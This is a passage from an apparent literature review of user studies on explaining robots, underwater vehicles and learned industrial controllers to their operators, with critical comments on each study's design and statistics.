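The control text serves as a placebo. Both explanation styles that gave the circumstances also did better than the two that didn't. This is not very surprising, because the question was what had gone wrong, and "low on power" is the answer. The study shows that people will use a correct diagnosis and that a description of the robot's movements doesn't replace one. It doesn't show what happens when the diagnosis is wrong, as with the dirty camera at the parts feeder.

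The result for action and history is the most worrying. People had already watched the robot slow down and stop, so the text mostly repeated what they knew. It made them more confident, while their answers became slightly, but not significantly, less accurate. An operator in that position might confidently send a technician to the wrong fault.

At the end, everyone rated their trust in the robot. Trust was highest when explanations gave both history and circumstances, and significantly higher than with the control and action styles. Robb and colleagues conclude that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error, but they measured trust only once, so they can't show that it fell and recovered. The robot was also equally unreliable for every group, so the higher ratings don't mean that people judged its reliability more accurately. The researchers expect that expert operators might prefer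 shorter explanations.

### Several short reasons for specialists

*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study that questioned specialists, concerns a chat system for underwater vehicles, which often have a poor connection to the operator. A vehicle that starts spiralling upwards may be surfacing to get a GPS position or moving to a safer depth, and the data received so far may fit both explanations.

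The researchers had an expert watch recorded missions and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud, then turned these comments into a tree of possible reasons. When a user asks a question, the system uses the mission data to rule out reasons in the tree, labels each remaining one with high, medium or low confidence, and uses a template to put it into a sentence. The vehicles ran on commercial mission software, so again there was no learned policy, but the system generated its explanations automatically.

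All 21 participants worked on software for underwater vehicles as operators or engineers. They watched three missions, in groups of seven. One group saw every possible reason in detail, one saw only the most likely reason in detail, and one saw every possible reason in brief. The brief version of one reason was "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix", and the detailed version added where and why.

| Average rating | All reasons, detailed | One reason, detailed | All reasons, brief |
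|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 77% | 68% | 72% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were significant, and there brief reasons did better than both other kinds. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues therefore recommend giving operators several brief reasons.

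The evidence for this is weak, because participants rated their own understanding and nobody tested it. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's ratings of the three missions as if they came from three different people. The test statistic for the two kinds of understanding combined was 17.8. With one score per person, it could be that high only if the three groups' scores didn't overlap at all, which doesn't fit their averages and spread.

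One mission illustrates the advantage of listing alternatives. The vehicle's most likely reason changed as more data arrived, so people who had seen only one reason saw the system replace it with another. The researchers think this may be why that group trusted the vehicle least.

Short explanations may suit only people who already know the equipment. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier study of song recommendations in which full detail worked best. Trainees, too, might need the longer explanations.

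The researchers suggest that the same think-aloud method could explain neural networks. This is riskier, because the tree records what an expert believes about the vehicle. A sensible expert could misread a learned policy, as GPT-4 did when it explained searching robots as if they were rescuing people. Someone would first have to check that the tree matches the policy.

### Reasons, what-ifs and why-nots

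*Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of explanation for the behaviour of simulated boats and underwater vehicles. A causal explanation gives the reason for what the vehicle is doing. A what-if explanation describes what it would do if something changed, for example if the operator cancelled its return. A why-not explanation compares its behaviour with an alternative. The vehicles followed a plan rather than a learned policy, and replanned when something unexpected happened, such as meeting an obstacle.

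The 21 participants came from the robotics industry and universities, and 18 of them were familiar or very familiar with autonomous vehicles. They watched recorded missions with each kind of explanation and answered three-option questions, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Type of question | Causal | What-if | Why-not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's internal state, such as sensor readings | 68% | 56% | 36% |
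| Its position and surroundings | 47% | 77% | 78% |
| The reasons for its decisions | 100% | 55% | 76% |
| All questions | 76% | 60% | 70% |

The percentages are consistent with about three questions per person for each kind of explanation, or 63 answers per kind. Causal explanations would then lead why-not explanations by four answers, and the 36 per cent for internal states would be 4 right out of 11. The paper doesn't report significance tests for these differences.

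Causal explanations appeared as captions, while people had to pick a question to get the other two kinds. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that the captions left too little time to take in details about the surroundings. If so, the problem was with the display rather than with causal explanations. The test questions were also about what was happening in the video, but what-if explanations are about things that aren't happening. A fairer test of them would have been to ask people what the vehicle would do if its orders changed.

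The study also had no control condition in which participants answered the questions without an explanation. People who know about marine robots can learn a lot from watching a mission, so scoring above chance doesn't show that the explanations helped.

The researchers also trained small language models to write these explanations, using 8,051 examples generated by GPT-3.5. The paper doesn't specify whether the explanations in the test above came from a language model or from templates. In a separate comparison, people chose the best explanation for each of three situations. They chose templates written by experts 70 per cent of the time and the language model's text 15 per cent of the time, and liked both equally in most of the other cases. Each situation offered two templates and one text by the model, so random choices would have favoured templates by two to one. The actual ratio was nearly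 five to one, so the preference for templates is probably real.

### A robot that learned from its operators' driving

The closest case to a learned inspection policy comes from *Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments* (Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which demonstrated a wheeled robot trained to inspect an offshore platform by imitating people who had driven it by remote control. This is learning from demonstration, not reinforcement learning, but it also produces a neural network that operators can't read.

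The system works in five steps:

1. An operator drives the robot past the same inspection points five times, with the obstacles in different places.
2. The software infers which points the operator was heading for and labels each moment of the recording with its goal.
3. Neural networks learn to predict the robot's path for the next five seconds, and a controller uses the predictions to steer.
4. The software changes the network's inputs to find out which nearby objects affect the predicted path.
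5. A template combines those objects with the robot's heading and current behaviour, giving messages such as "Turning left to avoid a barrel".

The fourth step queries the network itself, so the message depends on what the network responds to, not on what an expert thinks it should respond to. If moving the barrel changes the path, the barrel matters to the prediction, but the words "to avoid" also attribute a purpose to the robot, which the analysis can't establish. The operators who drove the robot may have turned there for another reason, such as to get a better view of a gauge, while the barrel happened to be nearby each time. Five drives might not be enough for the network to distinguish between these reasons.

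The researchers left evaluation of the explanations for later work, and there seems to be no published test with operators. Such a test would be fairly easy to run because the network's predictions cover a fixed period. Operators could read a message and say where the robot will be in five seconds, then do the same after someone moves the barrel.

### What energy-system operators need explained

More recent work on learned industrial controllers deals with fixed equipment such as heating networks, compressors and pumps. These systems change slowly, so an operator has time to read an explanation, but the behaviour that needs explaining can last for days.

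*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran the heating network of a research factory for three days. Every three minutes it chose one of three settings for each of four devices: two units that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler, and a heat store. It kept the heat store constantly active, often switching between charging and discharging, and never turned on the second heat-and-power unit. The factory's usual rule-based controller behaves very differently.

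The researchers argue that operators need an explanation of such patterns, not just of single actions. From a local explanation, operators might correctly learn that the store is charging because a tank is too cool. However many of these they read, they wouldn't learn why the second unit is always off. For that they need a global explanation, and it should also be contrastive, because operators will compare the new controller with the one they know.

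Part of the explanation lies in choices the engineers made before training. Lademann and colleagues think the controller behaves this way because it receives no forecasts of prices or demand, and because its reward and discount factor give too little weight to later savings. A method that uses only the current state and the network's output wouldn't reveal these causes.

The researchers worry that unfamiliar behaviour will make operators less willing to accept the learned controller, although they didn't ask any operators. In simulation, the learned controller cost less than the rule-based one and kept closer to the target temperature. In the real factory, it cost slightly more and missed the target by 3.5 degrees on average, compared with 1.1 for the rule-based controller. The real trials were short and started from different conditions, so the difference in cost may be due to chance. Even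 so, operators would have had good reason to be reluctant, and an explanation that persuaded them to accept this controller would not have helped them.

The factory also has a safety system that returns control to the old rules whenever a storage temperature leaves its permitted range. While the old rules are in control, even an accurate explanation of the learned policy misdescribes what the plant is doing. The display should therefore show which controller is active.

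*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can already compare a learned controller with a familiar one. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated process in which two pumps move water between four tanks, and the learned controller keeps the lower two at set levels. A user can ask "Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?" A language model then writes that controller as a program, another checks it, and a simulator shows how the water levels would have changed. The user can also ask for "more conservative" behaviour, which the system turns into more gradual changes of pump voltage.

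With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 matched 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions to the right kind of explanation. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, and no operators took part. Every comparison also depends on the simulator. In the heating network, the learned controller did better on temperature in a calibrated simulation, but the old one did better in the real plant, so a simulated comparison could have misled operators about which controller was better on temperature.

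Most other work in this area reports which inputs matter most. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, studied a learned controller for factory air compressors that used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed one. They applied SHAP, a method that divides a network's output into a contribution from each input, and found that air pressure and forecast demand had the most influence. They also built artificial situations, such as pressure and demand rising together, and checked whether the controller's response made physical sense. Engineers can compare those responses with what they know about compressors more easily than they can a list of contributions. The method does not involve operators at any step.

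Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, apply SHAP to an industrial cooling system. Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, applied it to a factory scheduler and criticised the field for neglecting the audience and what people in the industry already know. They also found that most methods link inputs to outputs without establishing causes. For the heating network, SHAP could rank the storage temperatures by influence without answering the operator's question about the second unit.

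### Learned advice in a simulated control room

The closest study to a user test of a learned industrial controller used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) gave 47 people three emergencies to handle, including a failing nitrogen supply. Everyone had written procedures on the screen. About half also had an advice panel that named the likely cause, summarized the procedure, and suggested an exact control setting.

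A policy trained by reinforcement learning calculated the setting, and the cause came from a separate probability model that experts had built. That model also gives a range for the setting. The panel is designed to show the operator the policy's exact value only if it falls within this range, and otherwise to show just the range. This is similar to Klymenko's rule checks on a language model's text, and it is a sensible way to use a policy that nobody can interpret.

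People with the panel reacted sooner, recovered from alarms faster and reported a lighter workload, but they scored lower on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation. (The abstract says awareness increased, but the results section reports the opposite.) Both groups did about equally well at bringing the plant back to normal, though the group without advice had the better overall performance score. When a second critical alarm followed the first, people with the panel had trouble recovering the plant and following the suggested settings precisely.

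Abbas and colleagues report no significance tests for these group differences, so the results suggest a risk but don't establish it. The advice may have let people respond without working out what was wrong, which saves time until the advice fails to solve a problem.

The study can't show whether explaining the policy would have prevented this, because the panel explained the fault but not why the policy had chosen that setting. The panel also presented the cause, the procedure and the number together, so it's unclear which of them made people faster. A follow-up could give everyone the same settings but show only half of them the reasons.

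The participants were probably not experienced operators either. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which appears to describe the same series of experiments, reports 92 participants with an average age of 25, mostly master's students in chemical engineering.

### Testing with a plant's own operators

There seems to be no published study that explained a learned industrial controller's policy to its operators and then tested their understanding. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) had already named an evaluation with plant operators as the next step for its system, which used reinforcement learning to write plant procedures and explain why they were valid.

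ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company, put reinforcement learning in control of part of a chemical plant. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers trained the controller further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy savings were unclear. Operators then reviewed its recommendations before it ran the process by itself. This review lets people who know the plant catch bad advice, but their agreement with a recommendation doesn't show that they can predict the next one.

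Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed and observed ten control-room operators in the pulp industry for *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces*. The operators' main goals were to keep the pulp's quality close to its target, the process stable, and the output manageable for the rest of the plant. Explanations for them should probably address those goals rather than a network's inputs.

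ITEA's *EXPLAIN Guidebook*, on explainable AI for the process industries, warns that operators often don't distinguish between an AI model and its explanation. They could therefore reject a good controller because its explanation is poor, or accept a bad one because its explanation is convincing. The guidebook recommends evaluating the model and the explanation separately.

A plant may have only ten or so control-room operators, far fewer than the 43 per group in the earlier sample-size example. A study would need either to include several plants or to ask each operator many questions and have a modest aim, such as finding explanations that mislead. A good first question for the heating network is whether operators who have read an explanation of the learned controller can predict if the second unit will come on when electricity prices rise.
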